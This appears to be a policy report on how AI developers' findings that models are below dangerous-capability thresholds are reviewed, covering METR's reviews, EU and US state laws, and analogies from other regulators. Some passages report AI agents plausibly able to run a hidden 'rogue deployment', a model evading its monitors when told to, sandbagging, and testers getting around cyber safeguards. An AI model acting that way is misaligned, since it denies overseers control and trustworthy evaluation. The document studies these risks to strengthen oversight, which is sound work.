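OpenAI arranged other outside tests of GPT-5, including tests of offensive hacking and of planning laboratory work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes these as a supplement to the tests under the company's own framework.

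OpenAI sought an outside review of how it tested its gpt-oss models, which it released that same month for anyone to download. It had fine-tuned the models to find out how much harm they could do, and outsiders examined its method. METR's *Featured Research* includes a summary of METR's gpt-oss work. Reviewing the method makes sense for a model that anyone can retrain, because a low score means little if the developer trained the model badly for the dangerous task. But a reviewer who examines only the method still depends on the developer for the result.

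For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the agents they used internally from 16 February to 16 March. METR could test internal models and read their chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

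METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. METR did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes METR's warning that this "could increase rapidly".

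The second part of that conclusion is an inability argument that outsiders made using evidence from four companies. METR recognised that the finding would hold only for a short time. This exercise is one of two outside reviews relevant to what Google's models can't do. The other, by Stephen Barrett's team, examined Google DeepMind's argument about scheming.

METR has also reviewed reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR responded to the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, 30 days after Anthropic published it. METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report came out on 8 May. Anthropic's policy did not require either review because the company had not concluded that it had crossed the research threshold.

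METR published its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day the model came out, after ten business days of outside access.

A developer can also release a model whatever an outside tester finds. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm that the safeguards worked, even though safeguards get more attention than below-threshold findings.

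### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it did not believe it had reached the research threshold. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to examine that claim. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November.

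METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. METR called this access "unprecedented", according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. A narrower measure, based on benchmark scores alone, gave 1.9 times. The table compares METR's results with the part of the threshold on the pace of progress.

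| What the threshold requires | What METR found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities | 1.9 times the earlier rate on benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect and its fastest extended pace without much help from AI | A comparison with the period before October 2025 |
| Automation has plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling | AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up |
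| Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues | A significant risk of further acceleration, and no clear bottleneck, though METR was not confident about this |

On these results, Anthropic was at or very near the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, commented on her colleagues' report and thought the threshold had "already been crossed". The other way to cross it, by building models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, looks further off. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mostly by assisting them.

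Productivity figures aren't enough to determine whether a model is below the threshold, because Anthropic's policy measures the rate of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average. But Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling research inputs does not necessarily double the output. If capabilities normally advance in a year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate means an increase of about 81-fold in a year.

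The result is close enough that the wording of the threshold matters. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports. If the rate of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase, and by itself would have raised the rate to 1.8. That would meet the policy's condition, which is a doubling in which AI plausibly played a substantial part. But Anthropic's wording in the Opus 5.5 system card, "AI-attributable 2×", could mean that AI has to double the rate by itself, and 1.8 would fall short of that.

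The review also showed that Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. METR read both the public and private versions of the August report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Some of the best evidence came from models that outsiders had never seen. According to thezvi, including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

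Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the redacted material, and the conclusions did depend on it. According to METR's summary, reposted in German by uncutnews.ch in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

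Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the danger. This is a better reason than commercial secrecy, which he also gave. It supports keeping the details from competitors, but not from a second qualified reviewer who would see them in confidence.

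The investigation is good evidence that voluntary review can work. Anthropic opened its records to people who then questioned its public account, and it let them publish their doubts. But METR was there by invitation, and Anthropic's policy would have allowed the August finding to stand without any outside review.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. As part of that effort, Anthropic committed to hosting third-party evaluators who would work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment.

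Evaluators already inside the company could see evidence before the chief executive approves a finding, when objections would be most useful. They might also notice that a test had gone badly even if nobody thought the model dangerous enough to call in a reviewer. How much they achieve will depend on what they can see and publish. There may also be too few of them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes.

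McCandlish said that the work behind METR's November report began well before the pledge and was separate from it, though he thought it showed why evaluators were a good idea. His statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) does not say who the embedded evaluators will be, when they will start or whether they will be free to publish. No evaluator embedded at either company appears to have published a finding by mid-November.

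McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market that month, when a finding that could commit it to delays would have been especially expensive. If its next Risk Report leaves out the kind of evidence it removed from METR's report, the policy will require an outside review if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold, but not if it concludes that it is still below.

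## What does the law require when no threshold is crossed?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that apply to advanced AI models whether or not they cross a capability threshold. A developer that finds its model below every threshold still has to write up how it assessed the danger. The table shows who sees that assessment and what happens if it is wrong.

Two terms in the EU's AI Act are easy to confuse. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm on a large scale. A "high-risk system" is an AI product for one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as sorting job applications.

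| Rule | What the developer must write | Who receives it | Must an outsider agree? | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | A report with test results, justifying why the risk is acceptable | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | No | The developer must update the report and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. The European Commission can fine breaches of the Act |
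| AI Act, Article 52 | Arguments that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk | The Commission | Yes, the Commission | If the arguments fail, the stricter rules apply |
| AI Act, Article 6 | An assessment that a listed system is not high-risk, and an entry in an EU database | The provider keeps the assessment, and the entry goes in the database | No | The provider has skipped duties that apply from December 2027 |
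| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments at release | The public | No | A penalty of up to $1 million if the developer misled people or broke its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | The public | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois' SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Much the same, plus an auditor's report from 2028 | The public, a state agency and the attorney general | No, but an auditor reports on compliance | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

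Only Article 52 makes a developer persuade someone outside the company, and it doesn't concern any particular dangerous capability.

### The European model report

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of this code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

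A developer that signs the Code must set measurable tiers for at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, it must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Every model under the Code, however dangerous, therefore has at least four below-threshold findings. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

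Before release, the developer writes a Model Report with "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The margins must account for the possibility that testing did not bring out the model's full capabilities, for later improvements in the model and, where relevant, for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose earlier below-threshold findings turned out to be wrong should therefore leave a wider margin.

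Much of what Stein-Perlman found missing from the public reports of 2025 must be in this one. The developer must give all the relevant test results, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the scores with human baselines where they apply. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples would have a 97 per cent chance of showing a fault that affected half of the runs, but only a 23 per cent chance if it affected one run in 20.

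The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. A regulator could therefore see information such as measurements of Anthropic's pace of research without competitors seeing it. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

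The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but the office doesn't have to approve it. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send its justification without delay, but the test results behind it could arrive three weeks after the model goes on the market.

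The Code also sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could draw out of the model, and must give it tools and software equivalent to those its users are expected to have. They must also use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart argued for a stricter standard, in which testers must outdo attackers, but the Code's version still lets the AI Office ask whether the testing behind a low score met a specific standard.

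Testers also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most dangers and methods. METR had half that time for its outside evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, though it did not present that work as a test under the Code.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Under the Code, a developer normally has to involve qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially. It can skip them for a particular danger if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

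- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk
- the developer knows of no other difference or reason to think that the risk has materially increased

This relief doesn't depend on a threshold. A model far below every tier still needs outside evaluators if it is clearly more capable than the reference, and a model that has reached a high tier may not need them if a similar model has already been through the process. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, can require an outside review only when a model crosses a research threshold. The European trigger is better because a developer can't avoid outside testing just by concluding that its model is below a threshold.

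The developer judges for itself whether two models are similar enough, but it must justify that judgement to the AI Office in the Model Report. The judgement could be wrong if the benchmarks are too easy. Two models may both score 98 per cent on a biology quiz even though one is far more capable than the other. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude such a quiz, but by mid-2025 models already had near-perfect scores on most published biology tests.

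The choice of reference model is another weak point. Any model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without going through the Code's assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. That could include OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though neither company properly explained its below-threshold finding. New flagship models would score too far above these two to benefit, but a small, cheap model might benefit.

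Newer reference models must have completed the full assessment. The Code doesn't make clear whether a model excused from outside evaluation counts. If it does, a developer could compare each model with the last one excused, and a series of minor increases could add up to a large one without any outside evaluation.

If a model loses its status as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped. Under the relief, the developer also doesn't have to give independent evaluators access after release. In some cases, it doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary either.

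A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find qualified ones. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. METR is struggling to hire enough researchers, so this exception may matter more than intended.

### Who has to be persuaded?

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than a set amount of computing power. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue when it notifies the Commission that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, it might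 argue that the model turned out surprisingly weak despite the computing power used to train it.

If the developer doesn't support these arguments well enough, the Commission must reject them and the model counts as having systemic risk, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission can also classify a model this way on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can raise an alert when it has reason to suspect a problem.

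Under Article 6, by contrast, a company whose product is on the list of sensitive uses can decide for itself that the product is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company has to document its assessment before putting the product on the market, but nobody else has to agree with it.

The Commission wanted to go further and end the duty to register such products in an EU database. Parliament and the member states' Council refused after the EU's data protection bodies objected, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final version of the omnibus, the July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, keeps the registration duty but asks for less information. The duties for high-risk systems on the list apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,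 a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

The register is useful because regulators can't question an assessment they don't know about. With it, they can see which companies have exempted their own products and choose some to examine.

The two articles differ partly because of how many products each covers. Very few models use enough computing power to fall under Article 52, so the Commission can read every argument it receives. Many more products are on the Article 6 list, and checking each one in advance would take far more staff. Frontier models resemble the Article 52 case because only a handful of companies make them, yet the Code lets their developers judge whether a model has reached a tier.

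### California, New York and Illinois

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place their heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Some of Illinois' duties start on the same date as New York's, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit don't start until January 2028.

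A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it sets its thresholds and tests whether a model has reached them. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much it used outside evaluators. These duties apply whether the result is above or below the threshold.

The engrossed version of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no minimum for elicitation and doesn't require the developer to explain why its results put the model below a threshold. A developer could therefore comply by publishing a summary of a few accurate sentences, unless its own framework promised more.

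The bill also does not expressly require developers to correct a summary when new evidence undermines it. If someone found a way to triple a model's scores six months after release, the EU Code would require the developer to update its Model Report. The Illinois bill would require a new summary if the developer released a substantially modified version of the model, but it is unclear whether it would require one for the same model with better tools.

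The legal definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some dangers. All three states define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the definition includes giving a person expert-level help, but for cyberattacks it covers only a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

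The data analyst who uses a model to attack a water company might therefore fall outside the definition, at least if the analyst directs the attack. A developer could leave that scenario out of its assessment and still satisfy the state laws. The EU Code covers it, because its definition of cyber risk includes lowering the barriers for malicious people.

No state penalises a developer simply for being wrong. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested its model carefully but missed a dangerous ability probably wouldn't have broken any rule, but one that honestly believed the results of poor tests might have, because its statement also had to be reasonable.

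The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, and much less for the leading developers. Delaying a major release by a week would cost far more.

### What would an Illinois auditor check?

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the company. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it has published and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. It can require the auditor to read this material on its premises or forbid the auditor from copying it.

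Lawyers disagree about what the auditor will examine. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit that checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Akerman likewise expects auditors to check whether developers keep to "their stated protocols". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes broader audits "examining model risks and mitigations".

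The bill's wording mostly supports the narrower reading. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the internal controls. The list doesn't require the auditor to test a model or repeat an evaluation.

How far the auditor looks into a below-threshold finding will therefore depend on what the developer has promised. If a company's framework promises only "appropriate" biological tests and the company runs one easy quiz, the auditor will struggle to find a deviation. If the framework promises ten attempts at each task, a version of the model without refusals, and the tools a skilled attacker would have, the auditor can check the records to see whether the testers did all of that. The law gives a company that dislikes audits a reason to write a vague framework.

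An auditor can examine the finding itself only through the bill's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban is in the same section as these duties, and the audit covers the whole section. If a developer has announced that its model is below a threshold, the auditor could ask whether that statement was reasonable given the evidence the company had. The auditor would not decide whether the finding was correct, but could expose a developer that ignored its own staff's doubts or left out the tests on which the model did well.

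An audit also comes too late to affect most releases, so it is more likely to improve the developer's next finding than to correct the one audited. A developer could publish a finding in February and have it audited the following January, by which time the developer may have replaced the model twice. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

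### How OpenAI reads its duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework OpenAI has to keep under the EU Code, so it may leave out commitments OpenAI has made to the AI Office.

For most dangers, the framework sorts models into three tiers. For cyberattacks and biology, the top two tiers closely match High and Critical in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but the legal framework covers much smaller harms, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage rather than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

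OpenAI doesn't explain why the same capability should mark the danger point for both. The choice may be reasonable for biological weapons, since a novice would probably need similar help to make one that killed 50 people or 5,000. It is harder to accept for cyberattacks, because a model in the lowest tier can give "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods, and one such operation could conceivably cause $1 billion in damage.

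The tiers have other gaps, and each affects what a below-threshold finding can mean.

| Danger | The published tiers | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The top tier closely matches Critical | OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical, which leaves no published tier above it, although the Code requires a tier the model hasn't reached |
| Harmful manipulation | None described, as OpenAI's approach is "exploratory" | The Code requires measurable tiers for this danger, and a model can't be below a threshold that doesn't exist |
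| Loss of control | The middle tier combines expert-level work with the ability to reliably evade monitoring | OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors when told to, but none of the three ratings in its system card covers this danger |

OpenAI may have addressed some of this in the full version. It says the loss-of-control tiers, except those on self-improvement, are exploratory too and may change substantially.

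Some of OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's. The Code requires developers to send an updated Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed or another exception applies. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update the report, and won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't "materially" changed. It also says it "may" get help from outside experts, while the Code requires outside evaluation unless the model qualifies for an exemption. These phrases don't reduce OpenAI's duties under the Code, but they suggest the company wants to keep as much discretion as it can.

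OpenAI also mentions its "cannot rule out" findings, but only as an example of past practice. It doesn't promise to treat every doubtful case that way.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group complained that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that came with the model's High rating for cybersecurity. It did not dispute the rating itself. The law also prohibits developers from making misleading statements about their compliance.

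According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

OpenAI's defence therefore relied on its own negative finding about autonomy. But the Midas Project could complain only because OpenAI had accepted the High rating, which came with a written promise. If OpenAI had rated the model below High, the group would have had to argue that the rating itself was misleading, and most of the evidence for that would have been inside the company.

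OpenAI also interpreted its policy in the same document that reported on the model. It is hard to hold a company to its framework, even a legally binding one, if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on release day.

### Enforcement so far

Outsiders such as the Midas Project can complain, but only California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits over violations.

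Employees are better placed to know whether a test was weak, but their legal protection varies by state. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

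The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Before fining a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and let the developer respond with evidence, according to the rules of procedure on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission can investigate and request measures before opening formal proceedings, so a case could be under way without the public knowing.

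No fine, court case or formal decision about a below-threshold finding appears to have become public under any of these laws by mid-November 2026, and California doesn't appear to have announced an outcome on the Midas Project's complaint. The lack of public enforcement is weak evidence about whether developers are complying, because the Commission had been able to impose fines for little more than three months and New York's law was not yet in force.

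## Why is the finding reviewed less, and what would review take?

Reviewers can't check every claim a developer makes about every model, so someone has to choose which to check. Reviewing below-threshold findings more lightly makes sense if they are less likely to be wrong, or if mistakes in them do less harm. Other facts help explain why these findings get less attention, but don't justify it.

### Which reasons justify lighter review?

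Most AI models are far from being able to help someone build a weapon, so reviewing all of them would mostly confirm the obvious. Also, a model above the threshold is dangerous without safeguards, while a below-threshold finding leads to harm only if it is wrong.

How much review this justifies depends on how likely the finding is to be wrong. Suppose a review costs *R*, the finding has a probability *q* of being wrong, the review would catch a share *s* of wrong findings, and each uncaught one causes an expected harm of *H*. The review is worth its cost if *q* × *s* × *H* is greater than *R*.

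Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs $200,000 and catches half of all mistakes. If each uncaught mistake carries a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion attack, *H* is $10 million, and the review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 4 per cent. If the attack would cost $100 billion, the cutoff falls to 0.04 per cent.

A small model that fails beginners' exercises could be under both cutoffs. A frontier model whose predecessor came close to a threshold is very unlikely to be under the lower one. The argument therefore justifies exempting weak models, but not the strongest models that a company has found to be below a threshold. Regulators also need to identify the weak models without relying on the finding itself. They could do this roughly by looking at computing power, research spending and scores on general benchmarks.

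There are also too few reviewers. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. He quotes Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work.

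This shortage of experts justifies doing fewer reviews, but not letting the developer's conclusion determine which findings are reviewed. If there are enough experts for five reviews a year, they could review the five findings with the weakest support, whether those findings place a model above or below a threshold. The rules may also be partly causing the shortage, since few people will train for work that nobody is required to commission.

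Reviewers usually have a document about safeguards to start from when a model crosses a threshold, but may have only a line in a capability report when it doesn't. This explains why below-threshold findings get less attention, but it doesn't justify the neglect, because companies and legislators decide which documents to require. The EU Code already requires a justification in both cases.

Cost also gives developers a reason to prefer a negative finding. A company that says its model has crossed a threshold may have to delay a release or pay for new protections, while one that says its model is below it can carry on. This is a reason to check negative findings about a model's capabilities more carefully than positive ones, which are less doubtful when they cost the company money. After a positive finding, people still need to check the safeguards that follow from it.

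A company can sometimes benefit from sounding cautious, however. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter rules and announced a delay in training its next model. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, accuses AI companies of fearmongering to protect themselves with barriers they will define. A single day's share price is weak evidence, and a delay a company chooses is different from one forced by a finding. But reviewers shouldn't take an alarming finding entirely on trust either.

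Sensitive evidence is a reason for confidential review, but it doesn't explain why negative findings should get less review than positive ones. Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is often more dangerous than evidence that it hasn't. A working attack on a browser, for example, would help a criminal far more than a list of exercises that a model failed.

### How nuclear, medical and environmental regulators handle it

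Regulators in other fields also face decisions that a stricter procedure isn't necessary. The table compares three of them with AI companies' own policies.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who sees the reasons, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a US nuclear plant needs no prior approval | The operator | The regulator gets a summary at least every 24 months and inspects a sample of the records |
| A change to a US medical device needs no new clearance | The manufacturer | The regulator, if it inspects or asks |
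| A project in the EU needs no environmental assessment | A public authority | The public, when the authority releases its decision |
| An AI model is below the developer's own threshold | The developer | Some staff before release, and the public as far as the capability report explains it |

#### Nuclear plants

US nuclear operators change their plants too often for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve every change. Under section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator can go ahead without prior approval if the change doesn't affect the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria.

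Four of the criteria cover any more-than-minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction. Two cover accidents of a new kind and malfunctions with a new result. The other two cover changes to the design limits of the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the methods used in the plant's safety analysis.

That last criterion would be useful in AI. A nuclear operator can't avoid review by switching to a more favourable way of calculating the risk. If an AI developer drops a hard test or redefines a threshold, its next model may be rated below the threshold because the method changed. Under company policies, such a change generally isn't a reason for outside review.

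The operator must write down why the change needs no approval. It must also send the NRC a brief description of each change, with a summary of the evaluation, at least every two years. Inspectors then examine a sample that includes both full evaluations and changes the operator screened out before a full evaluation.

Inspectors can miss problems even in the evaluations they sample. Southern California Edison used this rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and checks found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that inspectors had looked at the company's evaluation in 2009 and missed an opportunity to identify its weaknesses.

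This system would be hard to copy for AI, mainly because a nuclear operator compares each change with a safety analysis that the NRC has already reviewed. That accepted starting point gives "more than a minimal increase" a fairly clear meaning. No regulator has approved an equivalent analysis for a frontier AI model, and one training run can change a model far more than a new valve changes a power station. A two-year reporting interval would also be too long for models that companies replace within months.

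#### Medical devices

Many US medical devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k) clearance. Under section 807.81 of Title 21, the manufacturer needs a new clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change is significant. If it decides the change is not significant, it keeps the reasons in its own files, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may never see them.

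Of the three, this is the closest to what AI companies do and the weakest check. But unlike AI policies, the FDA's 2017 guidance on such changes advises manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, so the comparison includes the combined effect of a series of small changes. AI developers often compare a new model with their last one, so the baseline can change with every release.

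Manufacturers also have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, which gives the FDA a second chance to notice a bad decision. Misuse of an AI model is harder to trace because attackers have reason to hide it, and the first clear sign that a finding was wrong could be a disaster. The FDA can also have a device recalled, which isn't possible for a model that people have already downloaded.

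#### Environmental assessment

The EU's environmental assessment directive (2011/92/EU) divides projects into those that always need an assessment and those that need one only if they are likely to have significant effects. For the second group, the project's developer supplies information and a public authority decides whether an assessment is needed. The authority normally has up to 90 days to decide, and it must publish its decision and the main reasons for it, whether or not it requires an assessment.

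The EU began requiring authorities to give reasons for negative decisions after a dispute about this asymmetry. In *Mellor* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority didn't have to include its reasons when it decided that a project needed no assessment, though it had to provide them if an interested person asked. In 2014, the EU amended the directive so that authorities must state their main reasons whether or not they require an assessment.

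Member states can set thresholds below which projects need neither an assessment nor a decision about whether to do one, so authorities don't have to examine every small building site. A similar rule for AI could use size to exempt weak models and require a public decision, with reasons, for the rest.

An environmental authority can inspect a project's site, and neighbours who know the area can tell it if the developer has left out a river. But outsiders can't see what an unreleased AI model is capable of, so an AI regulator would depend heavily on the developer's tests unless it ran its own. The regulator would also have to leave some of its best evidence out of its published reasons.

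### What would better review cost?

Researchers, companies and regulators in other fields have suggested or used several ways to improve checks of negative findings. The effort estimates in the table are rough judgements. For scale, METR spent eleven weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic, and Barrett's team spent four person-months on one written argument.

| Remedy | Likely cost | Access that reviewers need |
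|---|---|---|
| Stating in advance what would change the conclusion | Hours or days for each test | None, or a sealed copy of the marks |
| A short inability argument for every frontier model | Days for each model | The argument, with sensitive details in a confidential version |
| Random audits | Weeks for each finding | Test records, transcripts and the staff who ran the tests |
| Independent re-elicitation | Weeks or months, plus computing power | The model without refusals, its reasoning and, ideally, the ability to fine-tune it |
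| Tighter review near the threshold | Low for most models, high for a few | More at each stage |
| Affirmative safety | Months for each major model, plus a capable regulator | Everything relevant to the argument |

#### Fixing the conclusion in advance

Before testing, a developer can list the results that would lead it to say that a model had crossed the threshold, or that it could no longer rule this out. The list should include a rule for combining tests, such as "any two of these four".

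A developer uses some mark whenever it decides that a score is low enough, and readers can criticise a poor mark only if they know what it is. Publishing the marks is therefore useful even if, as some developers may object, nobody yet knows where to set them. OpenAI surveyed 14 experts for its Critical biology tests and still called the marks preliminary. If a developer discovered halfway through that a test was broken, it could override the mark, as long as it published the original and explained the change. If publication would help competitors, the developer could give the marks to an outside body before testing began.

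#### A short argument for every frontier model

A page or two on why the model couldn't cause the harm would give reviewers a document to examine even when the model had crossed no threshold. In its policy, Anthropic recommends something similar for the whole industry, though only for one danger. It says developers should argue that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. If developers must make this argument as soon as the risk is plausible, the first version could be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations".

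As the model became more capable and the risk harder to rule out, the developer would add other evidence, such as restrictions on the model, monitoring, and tests of whether it tends to deceive people. The developer then wouldn't have to write a safety argument from scratch when the model crossed a threshold. Anthropic also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, which would reduce paperwork for a company that releases many similar ones.

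One objection is that companies would produce boilerplate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and another "for real".

He is right that requiring a company to write something can't make it candid. But a specific false reason is easier to expose than a conclusion given without reasons. If a developer writes that its model can't carry out a multi-stage attack, an employee or outside researcher who has seen it do so can point to the false sentence. This works only if somebody reads the argument and a misleading one has consequences.

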